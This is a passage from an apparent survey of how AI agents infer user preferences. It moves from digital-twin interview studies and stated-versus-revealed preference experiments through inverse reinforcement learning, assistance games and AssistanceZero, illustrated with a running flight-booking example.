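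The twins' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money, and the richer information did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) used dilemmas instead of games. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions about topics such as their fears, their priorities and the compromises they had made, then three to five more based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions with no correct answer, such as how they would respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels plans. GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

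The model predicted 40.0 per cent of answers correctly with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Choosing the most popular answer among the other participants was right 40.7 per cent of the time. The model did better than random guessing, which would have scored about 25 per cent, but reading the interviews did not measurably improve its predictions. With only 46 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its margin of error makes a gain of more than about four percentage points unlikely.

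These dilemmas were hypothetical, so this study, like the survey study, predicted what people would say from other things they had said. The predictions worked for general attitudes but not for choices between several reasonable courses of action. A gap between what people say and what they do therefore can't by itself explain the difference in results.

### What the transcripts lacked

A prediction can be wrong because the transcript lacks the necessary information or because the model fails to use it. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review all 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas to distinguish the two. In 85 per cent of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. In the other 15 per cent, it judged that GPT-5 had overlooked evidence, failed to combine it or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A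 second model, from the GPT-6 family, repeated the audit and attributed slightly more of the errors to the transcript, but no human checked the verdicts.

An auditor that knows the right answer may find evidence for it in hindsight, so the researchers also had Claude read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant material for 52 per cent of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but in only nine of these had the person said anything explicit about that kind of situation. The option the material favoured was the person's actual choice 35 per cent of the time. Always guessing the popular answer would have been right more often, in 48 per cent of the same cases.

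The flight example shows that relevant evidence can be almost useless. Suppose the traveller tells an interviewer that they hate wasting money but that their time matters too. If 70 per cent of price-driven travellers and 75 per cent of time-driven ones would say this, the probability that the traveller is price-driven moves from 0.70 to about 0.69. The old booking with the nine-hour stopover moved it to 0.90. The remark is sincere and relevant, but both types of traveller make it about equally often. Su and colleagues call this a *diagnosticity gap*. People describe values and habits that bear on a decision, but seldom say how they would decide when two of those values conflict.

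Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, describe a similar problem statistically, using four public datasets. A person's answer to a question has four parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular reaction to that question + noise

Suppose travellers rate on a five-point scale how much they would mind a night in an airport, and the average is 3.5. One traveller tends to rate everything 0.2 above average, and rates this a further 1.0 higher because they once spent a miserable night on a terminal floor. An agent most needs to predict that 1.0. Ahn and colleagues found that such reactions to particular questions account for about 8.5 times as much of the variation between people as general tendencies do. Much of the accuracy that studies report comes from predicting the average answer. Giving a model a richer description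 of the person, switching models, and training on human answers all left most of the reactions to particular questions unexplained.

This does not fully fit Park and colleagues' results. Their best twins agreed with the person they represented 73 per cent of the time and with a generic twin 64 per cent of the time, so they clearly reflected something specific to that person. The difference probably depends on how much the interview and the test overlap, and perhaps also on the model.

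Some of the failure on the dilemmas may have had causes other than the interview. The 25 questions included five pairs that posed the same trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same side both times in only 33 per cent of cases. Under the study's scoring rules, random answers would have matched about 29 per cent of the time. Perhaps the two forms differed in ways that mattered to people, or perhaps many participants had no settled view. Unlike Park and colleagues, Su and colleagues did not repeat the questions later, so nobody knows how well even a perfect interviewer could have done.

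The transcripts did contain information about personality. At least one of GPT-5's two guesses at a participant's Myers-Briggs type (one of 16 in a popular personality scheme) was right 54 per cent of the time when the follow-up questions were included, compared with 33 per cent without them. But the follow-ups barely improved its estimates of the Big Five traits, so Park and colleagues' much larger study is still better evidence that interviews reveal traits.

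### Whether a better conversation helps

Asking more follow-up questions might bring out what interviews miss. Deng and colleagues tested this in an experiment whose design and main analyses they had registered in advance. They randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two interviews about replacing windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 people follow-up questions about their answers, while 154 people recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same topics.

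The AI interviewer did better than the fixed questions by most measures. People talked to it for nearly twice as long (8.1 minutes compared with 4.3) and covered more themes. At roughly equal cost, its interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from the fixed questions.

The researchers then built a twin of each participant and used it to predict the participant's reactions to real advertisements, which the interviews had not mentioned. Participants rated two mailers and two commercials on five-point scales and ranked two sets of three marketing claims. With either kind of interview, the twins missed the ratings by about one point on average and put about 67 per cent of the pairs of claims in the right order. Twins built only from demographics were slightly worse, missing the ratings by about 1.1 points and ordering 63 to 66 per cent of the pairs correctly. The interviews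 may not account for all of this small difference, because the twins built from them also used the participants' answers to questionnaires about such things as price consciousness.

Su and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. Twenty-six of their participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions. Accuracy on the dilemmas was 40.2 per cent using transcripts with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4 per cent using transcripts with the fixed ones.

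Deng and colleagues' twins predicted a person's ratings of one commercial better when they were also given that person's response to the other, including their comments. The same was true of the mailers. The average error fell from 1.03 points to 0.85, but the rankings did not improve reliably. Deng and colleagues suggest that one response shows how generous a person is with their ratings, which carries over to the next advertisement, but reveals less about how they would trade one benefit against another.

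Participants often reacted to an advertisement quickly and by feel, while their twins gave more analytical explanations that drew on the person's circumstances. Even when the twins had the participants' own comments on an advertisement, their predicted ratings were off by about 0.74 points.

The list of needs may be the more useful thing an agent gets from a long conversation. An interviewer that asks follow-up questions can learn that a traveller has a bad back or must arrive before a school play. The agent then knows what to look for when it compares flights, even if it still has to find out how much the traveller would pay to avoid an uncomfortable seat.

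### Rankings and instructions

Few people will give an assistant a two-hour interview. They are more likely to tick some boxes on a settings page or write a few sentences of instructions. Two experiments have compared such settings and instructions with people's choices.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied when people want an AI system to offer to draft an email. They had GPT-5 write 16 scenarios about an imagined project manager's inbox, then checked them. The scenarios varied in the urgency of the email, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and from each pair picked the one in which they would rather have help. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

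Participants ranked urgency first on average, but urgency had no overall relationship with what they chose. Effort was the only factor that reliably predicted their choices. Of the 750 choices, a simple scoring rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7 per cent correctly, one that weighted all four factors equally predicted 58.9 per cent, and one based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3 per cent.

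Participants rated urgency and effort as almost equally important, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. The rule for stated preferences turned that near-tie into weights of 40 per cent for urgency and 30 per cent for effort. The behavioural weights had an unfair advantage because they came from the same choices they then predicted, and the difference between the two rules was 27 choices out of 750. Some of the advantage seems real, because a machine-learning model still correctly predicted 60.5 per cent of choices it had not seen.

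The researchers also argue that people exaggerated urgency in hindsight, since 20 per cent mentioned it when explaining a choice on the spot, and 66 per cent did when looking back at the end. But the later answers were longer and mentioned nearly three times as many factors, so urgency's share of all the factors mentioned rose only from about 20 to 23 per cent. The choices were also hypothetical, and urgency may matter most when people face a real deadline, which nobody in the study did.

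Ellis and Huang ran a stronger test because their participants had money at stake. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries. The participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could see their own choices as they wrote. Afterward, they made 13 similar new choices. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the person's first 13 choices, and another saw only the instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write carefully.

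The agent given the person's earlier choices matched 74 per cent of the new ones, and the agent given the person's instructions matched 71 per cent. An agent given no information about the person matched 65 per cent, so the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. A standard economic model fitted to each person's first 13 choices matched 75 per cent, about the same as the agent given the choices, so the language model used most of the information in them.

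The agent needed only two choices to match the results from the instructions, provided they came from the more difficult pairs. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, brought it only to 68 per cent, because nearly everyone chooses the same way in those.

Ellis and Huang then had Claude write the instructions, based on each person's first 13 choices. An agent that followed these instructions matched 73 per cent of the new choices, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent that saw the choices themselves. So written instructions can convey what the agent needs, though people had trouble writing them. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters and often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and referred much more to expected value. But instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than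 the participants' own.

The gap between choices and instructions was widest among people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. For example, someone may prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. When both probabilities are divided by four, they may prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. Many people choose this way, but this pattern is hard to put into an instruction. Among people who showed no such patterns, the two agents did about equally well.

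The overall figures also don't show how much individuals differed. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. People could not tell which group they were in. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, only 56 per cent of those for whom one agent was better picked that agent, which is not reliably different from chance. An agent therefore cannot find out which method works better for a user by asking whether they would rather explain or demonstrate.

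The experiment suited prediction from past choices, since many of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones. Past bookings would be similarly useful to an agent that buys the same commuter flight every month. Written instructions can also describe new circumstances, which the experiment did little to test. A traveller can write "I'm bringing a baby this time", which no old booking will contain.

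### Asking about the decision itself

In these studies, what people said about themselves predicted their attitudes and traits well, at least on subjects the interview covered, but predicted their particular choices only weakly. The weak result for choices may not hold for everyday tasks, because none of the studies had an agent carry out a real errand. A person's choice in a dilemma about loyalty or fairness is harder to predict from an interview than a preference for aisle seats, which a single direct question would reveal.

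Defenders of interviews can also reply that these ones asked the wrong questions. Su and colleagues told their interviewer to understand the whole person, including their fears, blind spots and sense of meaning, so it is hardly surprising that the interviews described people better than they predicted their choices. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past behaviour in situations that resemble the decision to come. An agent that will book flights would ask about the last time the traveller could have saved several hundred dollars by accepting a long layover, rather than about their general outlook. The two lottery choices and the one commercial both suggest that a little evidence of this kind can help a lot. But Su and colleagues' fixed follow-ups already asked about past behaviour to some extent. They asked people to describe a forced compromise, or a time they broke one of their own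 rules, and the answers did not make the predictions more accurate.

In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes training a model to interview well. He argues that standard personality tests waste questions because everyone gets the same ones, regardless of what is already known about them. Simply telling a language model to ask good questions may not help, since it has seen few examples of efficient interviewing and may imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst.

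Gwern's method starts with a large collection of questionnaires in which each person has answered many questions under an ID number. A model learns to predict people's answers and to guess from a series of answers which person gave them. The better a question is, the more its answer raises the probability of the right ID. If a yes-or-no question divides 1,024 equally likely people in half, the answer doubles the probability of the right person, and ten questions that each halve the remaining group would identify that person. A computer can search the existing data for the sequences of questions that identify each person fastest. The model then trains on those sequences as examples of good interviews. To get beyond the questions in the original questionnaires, Gwern would have the model simulate thousands of people, ask them new questions and repeat the process.

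This is a proposal without experimental results, but it addresses a real weakness. An interviewer trained this way would have no reason to ask a question that everyone answers alike, or one whose answer it could already guess. (How an agent can choose questions during a conversation is the subject of a later section.)

Questions that predict someone's personality may not help predict their decisions. Gwern expects that once the model has located someone in "personality space", it can predict their answers to all further questions about personality. But Su and colleagues' transcripts improved guesses about personality type without helping to predict decisions. A question can distinguish one person from a thousand others without showing whether they would sit through a 14-hour layover. Current simulated twins are also more rational than the humans they represent, so an interviewer that practised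 on them might learn to ask questions that work only on them.

Training could instead reward questions for how well their answers predict decisions like the ones the agent will face. That would require records of people who had answered many questions and made many real choices of that kind. An airline or travel agency could collect these records more easily than a psychologist could, since it already has the bookings.

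## Inferring preferences from choices: inverse reinforcement learning

An airline's records show which tickets a traveller bought but not why. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating the preferences that would explain what a person did.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Four terms describe the task:

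- A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as which tickets are on sale and how many days remain before the trip.
- An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state, such as buying a ticket or waiting.
- A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may give each action a probability instead of picking one.
- A *reward function* gives a number for how good each state or action is. The decision-maker tries to make the total over time as large as possible.

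The value of an action therefore includes what it leads to. A traveller may do best to wait a week before buying a ticket if the fare is likely to fall. An observer who looked only at that week might conclude that the traveller did not want to go.

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the opposite problem of finding the reward function behind a record of optimal behaviour. A reward function explains the behaviour if, in every state, the person's action leads to at least as much total reward as any other action would have.

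An agent could copy a person's past choices instead of inferring the preferences behind them. For a traveller who takes the same flight every month, copying works until the airline drops the route. An agent that has inferred how the traveller weighs money against time can use those weights to choose among the remaining flights.

Suppose the traveller once bought a direct flight when the cheap one was also available. Ng and Russell's condition rules out every reward function that puts the cheap flight above the direct one. Many others remain, including one that values every flight at zero, which fits any choice because it makes all flights equally good. (The next section covers how much of this ambiguity an agent can remove.) Among the remaining functions, Ng and Russell favoured those under which the person's behaviour is much better than the alternatives.

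The condition is also too strict for real people. If the traveller buys the direct flight in March and the cheap one in May, and nothing else has changed, the only reward functions that meet the condition are those that give the two flights exactly the same reward.

### Matching the averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves an easier target. Their program does not have to find the person's true reward function as long as it ends up performing about as well as the person. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of what happens:

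reward = w₁ × fare + w₂ × hours of layover + w₃ × number of stops + …

The agent does not know the weights, but if its bookings have the same average fare, layover and number of stops as the traveller's, both sets of bookings earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the traveller's average reward exceeds the agent's by the most, works out the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the gap is small under any weights. Abbeel and Ng showed that this takes few rounds. The resulting policy does nearly as well as the traveller under the traveller's own, unknown reward function.

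This guarantee is useful but depends on the weighted sum. A traveller who always accepts a four-hour layover has the same average layover as an agent that alternates between direct flights and eight-hour layovers. The two are equally good only if the eighth hour in an airport is no worse than the first. The agent also only matches the person, so someone who books badly will get an agent that books about as badly.

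### Allowing for mistakes

People who know what they want still overlook a fare or book in a hurry. The *noisily rational* model of choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, allows for this. It assumes that people usually pick better options, and that they are less likely to pick a worse one the more they would lose by it. For a person of type θ choosing an option c:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × utility of c) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

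The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one.

With this formula, the agent can calculate from the utilities how likely each type of traveller is to make a given choice, without the made-up figures of the stopover example. The traveller once bought a direct flight when the cheap one was also on sale. With β set at 0.5, a time-driven traveller would do this with probability exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(0)), or 0.993, and a price-driven one with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(5)), or 0.119.

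| | Time-driven | Price-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of direct flight | 10 | 6 |
| Utility of cheap flight | 0 | 10 |
| Probability of choosing direct | 0.993 | 0.119 |
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Prior × probability | 0.298 | 0.083 |
| Posterior | 0.78 | 0.22 |

One past booking raises the probability that the traveller is time-driven from 0.30 to 0.78. The direct flight now has an expected utility of about 9.1 and the cheap one about 2.2, so the choice is no longer close.

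If the traveller had bought the cheap flight instead, the probability that they were price-driven would have risen from 0.70 to 0.997. That choice is much stronger evidence than buying the direct flight because the model treats larger mistakes as less likely. A time-driven traveller gives up 10 by taking the cheap flight, while a price-driven one gives up only 4 by taking the direct flight.

The inferred probability also depends heavily on β. The direct booking raises the probability that the user is time-driven to only 0.44 when β = 0.1, but to above 0.999 when β = 2. An agent that overestimates how carefully people choose can therefore become almost certain of a user's preferences after a single booking.

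*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied Bayes' rule to reward functions in general. The method combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to produce a probability for each possible reward function, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method produces a policy. A booking that does not fit a reward function makes that function less likely without ruling it out, so the method can handle the traveller who flies direct in March and cheaply in May.

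An agent with several plausible explanations for the user's choices still has to buy one ticket. If it will learn nothing more before it buys, it can choose the ticket with the highest expected utility, as in the first section.

### Comparing whole routes

Ramachandran and Amir's model treats behaviour as a series of separate steps, which can distort the results. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good routes between two places. One leaves the starting point by its own road, while the other two share a road and split later. A model that chooses step by step gives each of the two roads out of the starting point a probability of 50 per cent, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each.

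The same thing could happen on a booking site that first offers a choice between direct and one-stop flights, and then, for one-stop flights, a choice of two stopover cities. A traveller who likes all three tickets equally and picks among them at random will fly direct a third of the time. A step-by-step model predicts half the time, so the agent would wrongly infer a slight dislike of direct flights from the layout of the menu.

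Ziebart and colleagues compare whole routes instead. The probability of a route is proportional to exp(total reward of the route), so routes with equal total reward are equally likely, however the roads branch. They derived this formula from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching averages. Many patterns of behaviour have the same average features, so they used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random pattern that still matches the averages. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the program raises the value of motorways, and it keeps adjusting until the predicted averages match the real ones.

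They tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its most likely route matched the driver's for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 77.3 per cent for the step-by-step model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

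The drivers' learned preferences added about six points to the accuracy of a rule based only on speed. As with the digital twins in the previous section, much of the accuracy came from predicting what most people would do. The weights also described the drivers as a group. Ziebart and colleagues thought the method could be personalised by watching a single driver, but did not test this. Taxi drivers are also unusually well practised at choosing routes.

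### Corrections, interruptions and silence

An agent can learn from more than purchases. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that an agent can treat almost any reaction as a noisily rational choice. To do this, the agent needs to know what else the person could have done and what each of those options would have meant for the agent's behaviour. The table applies their idea to flights.

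| What the traveller does | What they chose from |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two itineraries | The two itineraries |
| Shortens the layover in a draft but keeps the airline | All the changes they could have made |
| Cancels as the agent is about to pay | Stopping the agent or letting it continue |
| Says "avoid Dallas" | Everything they could have said |
| Sets a standing rule to buy the cheapest ticket | All the rules they could have set |
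| Complains about a booking | The booking they got and the one they expected |

A standing rule is good evidence of what a user wants mainly in cases like those the user had in mind when writing it. If the traveller wrote "always buy the cheapest" when they only took one-hour domestic flights, the rule is good evidence of what they want on those flights but weak evidence of what they want on a trip to Washington. Jeon and colleagues took this point from earlier work on robots, where the reward functions engineers write often fail in situations the engineers didn't test.

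For the cancellation, suppose the agent is about to buy the cheap flight, and having no ticket yet has a utility of 4 for either type of traveller. With β = 0.5, a time-driven traveller would cancel with probability 0.88 and a price-driven one with probability 0.05. A cancellation therefore raises the probability that the traveller is time-driven from 0.30 to 0.89. The agent should also take the cancellation into account on later trips, since the traveller has shown that they would rather have no ticket than this one.

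By the same arithmetic, a traveller who does nothing is price-driven with a probability of 0.95, assuming that they were watching. The Washington Post writer did not stop Operator from buying the eggs because they had walked away from the computer, so their inaction did not show that they were willing to pay $31.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The agent usually has to guess which options the user had, and if it guesses wrong, for example because it doesn't know that the direct flight was full, it will infer the wrong preferences.

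When several pieces of evidence are independent given the person's preferences, the agent can multiply their probabilities, even if one is a purchase and another a complaint. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the type of feedback a person chooses is itself evidence. For example, a traveller who cancels a booking they could have edited probably dislikes more than one detail.

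AI companies already learn from comparisons on a large scale. To train a chat model, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and build a *reward model* that predicts them. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a form of IRL. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or part of a word, and the reward function is the missing piece that has to come from human data. A reward model built from many people's choices may give a reasonable prior for a new user, but it can't show whether this particular user minds a layover. (A later section covers agents that learn from one user's edits and conversations.)

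### What people leave behind

An agent can even learn from someone it has never seen act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Someone who did not care about it would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that it should go around the vase.

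Their algorithm simulates the past. For each possible reward function, it works out how likely a person with those preferences would be to leave the room in its present state, and it looks for the function that makes this state most probable. The algorithm can learn little from the carpet, which would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it.

The algorithm learned what to do as well as what to avoid. In one simulation, the robot had no instructions, but there were apple trees and a basket with two apples. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and picked more. In another, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice did not mind using up batteries to keep the train going. Two other methods, which penalise changes to the surroundings, avoided breaking the vase but let the train run down unless the robot's instructions mentioned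 the train.

The method failed when the vase was nowhere near Alice's usual path. She would never have broken it, whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preferences from seeing it intact, and walked into it.

These were small simulated worlds, and the researchers gave the robot a complete model of how each one worked and a list of the features that might matter. An agent could still apply the same reasoning to a traveller's calendar. If the calendar is crowded but the mornings after long flights are always free, the traveller has probably kept them free on purpose. One free morning after the only long flight on the calendar would be very weak evidence of this.

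### The wording of a request

People also choose their words. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still has obeyed, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Linguists and psychologists call this kind of reasoning *pragmatic*, and a standard mathematical version of it is the *rational speech acts* model, in which speakers choose words to help listeners understand them and listeners work backwards from the words to the meaning. Jeon and colleagues show that this model is equivalent to treating an instruction as a noisily rational choice.

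Suppose the traveller asks for the "cheapest flight, any airline". The last two words don't change the literal request, because "cheapest flight" already allows any airline, but they are still evidence of what the traveller wants. If 20 per cent of price-driven travellers would add them and only 4 per cent of time-driven ones would, the probability that this traveller is price-driven rises from 0.70 to 0.92.

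Drawing conclusions from what people leave out is riskier. An agent might infer that a traveller who didn't mention long layovers doesn't mind them. That inference is sound only if the traveller thought about layovers, and the one in Ellis and Huang's example did not. A pragmatic agent, which makes such inferences, would therefore have bought the wrong ticket with more confidence than a literal one.

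Words and actions together are more informative than either alone. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that uses both. In one test, a person in a simple computer game wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors. The person walks some way and then asks for help, for example with "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys.

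For each gem, CLIPS plans how the person and the assistant could reach it together. It uses the noisily rational formula to calculate how likely the person's steps are under that plan. It then picks out a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a certain key, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words are as a description of those actions. CLIPS combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule, and the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems.

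CLIPS does not count the assistant's own actions as evidence. If it did, an assistant that had not moved yet might infer that the plan did not require its help, and so stay still.

The table shows the average probability that different versions assigned to the person's true goal, over 30 problems in the gem game and 25 in a simulated home. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that the person wants three of each.

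| Evidence | Gem game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The 100 people who judged the gem problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and CLIPS's estimates closely matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.93. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, reached only 0.29, though current models are far stronger. The researchers designed the problems to require this kind of reasoning, and CLIPS evaluated each possible goal, which would not be feasible for most real errands. CLIPS also could not ask which key the person meant, a capability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left for future work.

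### When the person knows the agent is learning

Ordinary IRL assumes the person goes about their business while a program watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with this. The first is that an agent that adopted the preferences it observed would learn to want coffee in the morning, when it should learn to bring the person coffee. Having the agent maximise the person's reward easily fixes this. The second, harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A good teacher also points out where the spare beans are and explains what to do when something goes wrong.

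They therefore describe the situation as a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. At each step, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. Their only incentive to teach or learn is that doing so increases their shared reward.

A small example shows why a person would teach the robot through their choices. The person can make two items in total, paperclips or staples, and then the robot takes over. It can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they consider only their own output, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that they prefer staples, but not how slight the preference is, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one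 of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

In the best solution to this game, the person makes one of each if they value a paperclip at roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A robot running ordinary IRL would infer from the same action that the person is exactly indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to adapt their behaviour to what the system will learn from it. For example, a traveller might reject an acceptable flight with a seven-hour layover so that the agent stops suggesting long layovers.

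Simulations of robot navigation supported this. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned the most reward. A demonstrator trying to earn the most reward went straight to the best place on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robots did best when their model of the person's behaviour included a moderate amount of noise.

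Asking questions does not need a separate theory in an assistance game. The agent can buy the cheap flight, buy the direct one or ask about layovers, and it compares these actions by how much reward it expects to follow from each. A question earns nothing by itself, but it can lead to a better purchase. (A later section works out when that is worth the interruption.)

Assistance games are very hard to solve because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn and for how the person will respond. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows their own preferences. They also removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the simulated person taught the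 robot, which interpreted the person's behaviour as teaching. These games were still small, and until recently most experiments gave the person about ten possible goals or fewer.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The game is a version of Minecraft, in which players place and break blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The two share a reward, which rises by 1 for each correct change and falls by 1 for each incorrect one. The assistant can do some tasks while knowing little about the goal, such as digging out the foundations once the person has marked the outline, but it has to know more about the house to help with the decorations.

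The best of several versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built only 7 per cent of the house. Most of the blocks PPO placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare plans. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's work from about 200 actions to 158.

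The assistant had to train with simulated people, so the researchers compared eight ways of simulating them. Two assumed that people act almost optimally, and one of these approximated the noisily rational model. Those two simulations finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. They predicted real people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants trained with simulations that imitated recordings of five real people and added some planning. The noisily rational formula was a poor description of people carrying out hundreds of small steps, though it may still be adequate for a choice between two tickets.

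Finally, 16 people each built a house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate one. They had practised on the same house first, and the order varied to offset further learning. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human and 1.7 for the imitator. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

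The comparison with the imitator probably overstates the assistant's advantage, since the imitator learned from only about nine sessions of a human assistant. The study also doesn't test whether agents in assistance games ask good questions, because this assistant could only move around and place or break blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models, in which the model would talk to a simulated user with a hidden task, and a judge that knows the task would score the whole conversation. Current training often rewards a model for one good reply at a time, which they argue discourages clarifying questions. Scoring the whole conversation would reward a question that led to a better result several messages later.

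### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person already knows what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who learn what they want as they go, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers.

In the flight example, a time-driven traveller who has never had a long layover might book one to see what it is like, and hate it. With β = 0.5, that booking raises the agent's probability that the traveller is price-driven to 0.997. The traveller would then have to book three direct flights before the agent stopped choosing the cheap ticket.

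Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a very simple rule avoids this if the person's choices improve over time. The agent assumes the person's latest choice is the best one. Its total losses are then hardly greater than those the person incurs while learning. For the traveller above, the agent would switch to direct flights after the traveller first chose one.

But they also prove that no method can guarantee learning how much better the favourite is if the agent knows only that the person's choices improve. Someone who settles on booking only direct flights might be willing to pay an extra $50 for them, or an extra $500. The agent will choose well while the price difference stays the same, but may choose wrongly if it changes.

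Occasional mistakes provide the missing information, as long as they follow the noisily rational formula. If β is 0.5 and a traveller picks the direct flight 12 per cent of the time, the agent can work backwards to a utility difference of 4, which matches the price-driven traveller's utilities of 10 and 6. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting choices this way works even while the person is still learning, provided that the person's own estimates eventually become accurate. But the agent has to know β and see the same choice many times.

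## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

Different preferences can lead to the same behaviour, so an agent may watch a traveller's bookings for years and still not know what they want. More bookings would fix a shortage of data, but even an agent that knew exactly what the traveller would do in every situation might be unable to tell why. This is the problem of *identifiability*: whether the available evidence could single out one preference.

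### Different preferences, same choices

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An agent can ignore it, since someone who books flights presumably cares about something, but other ambiguities are harder to dismiss.

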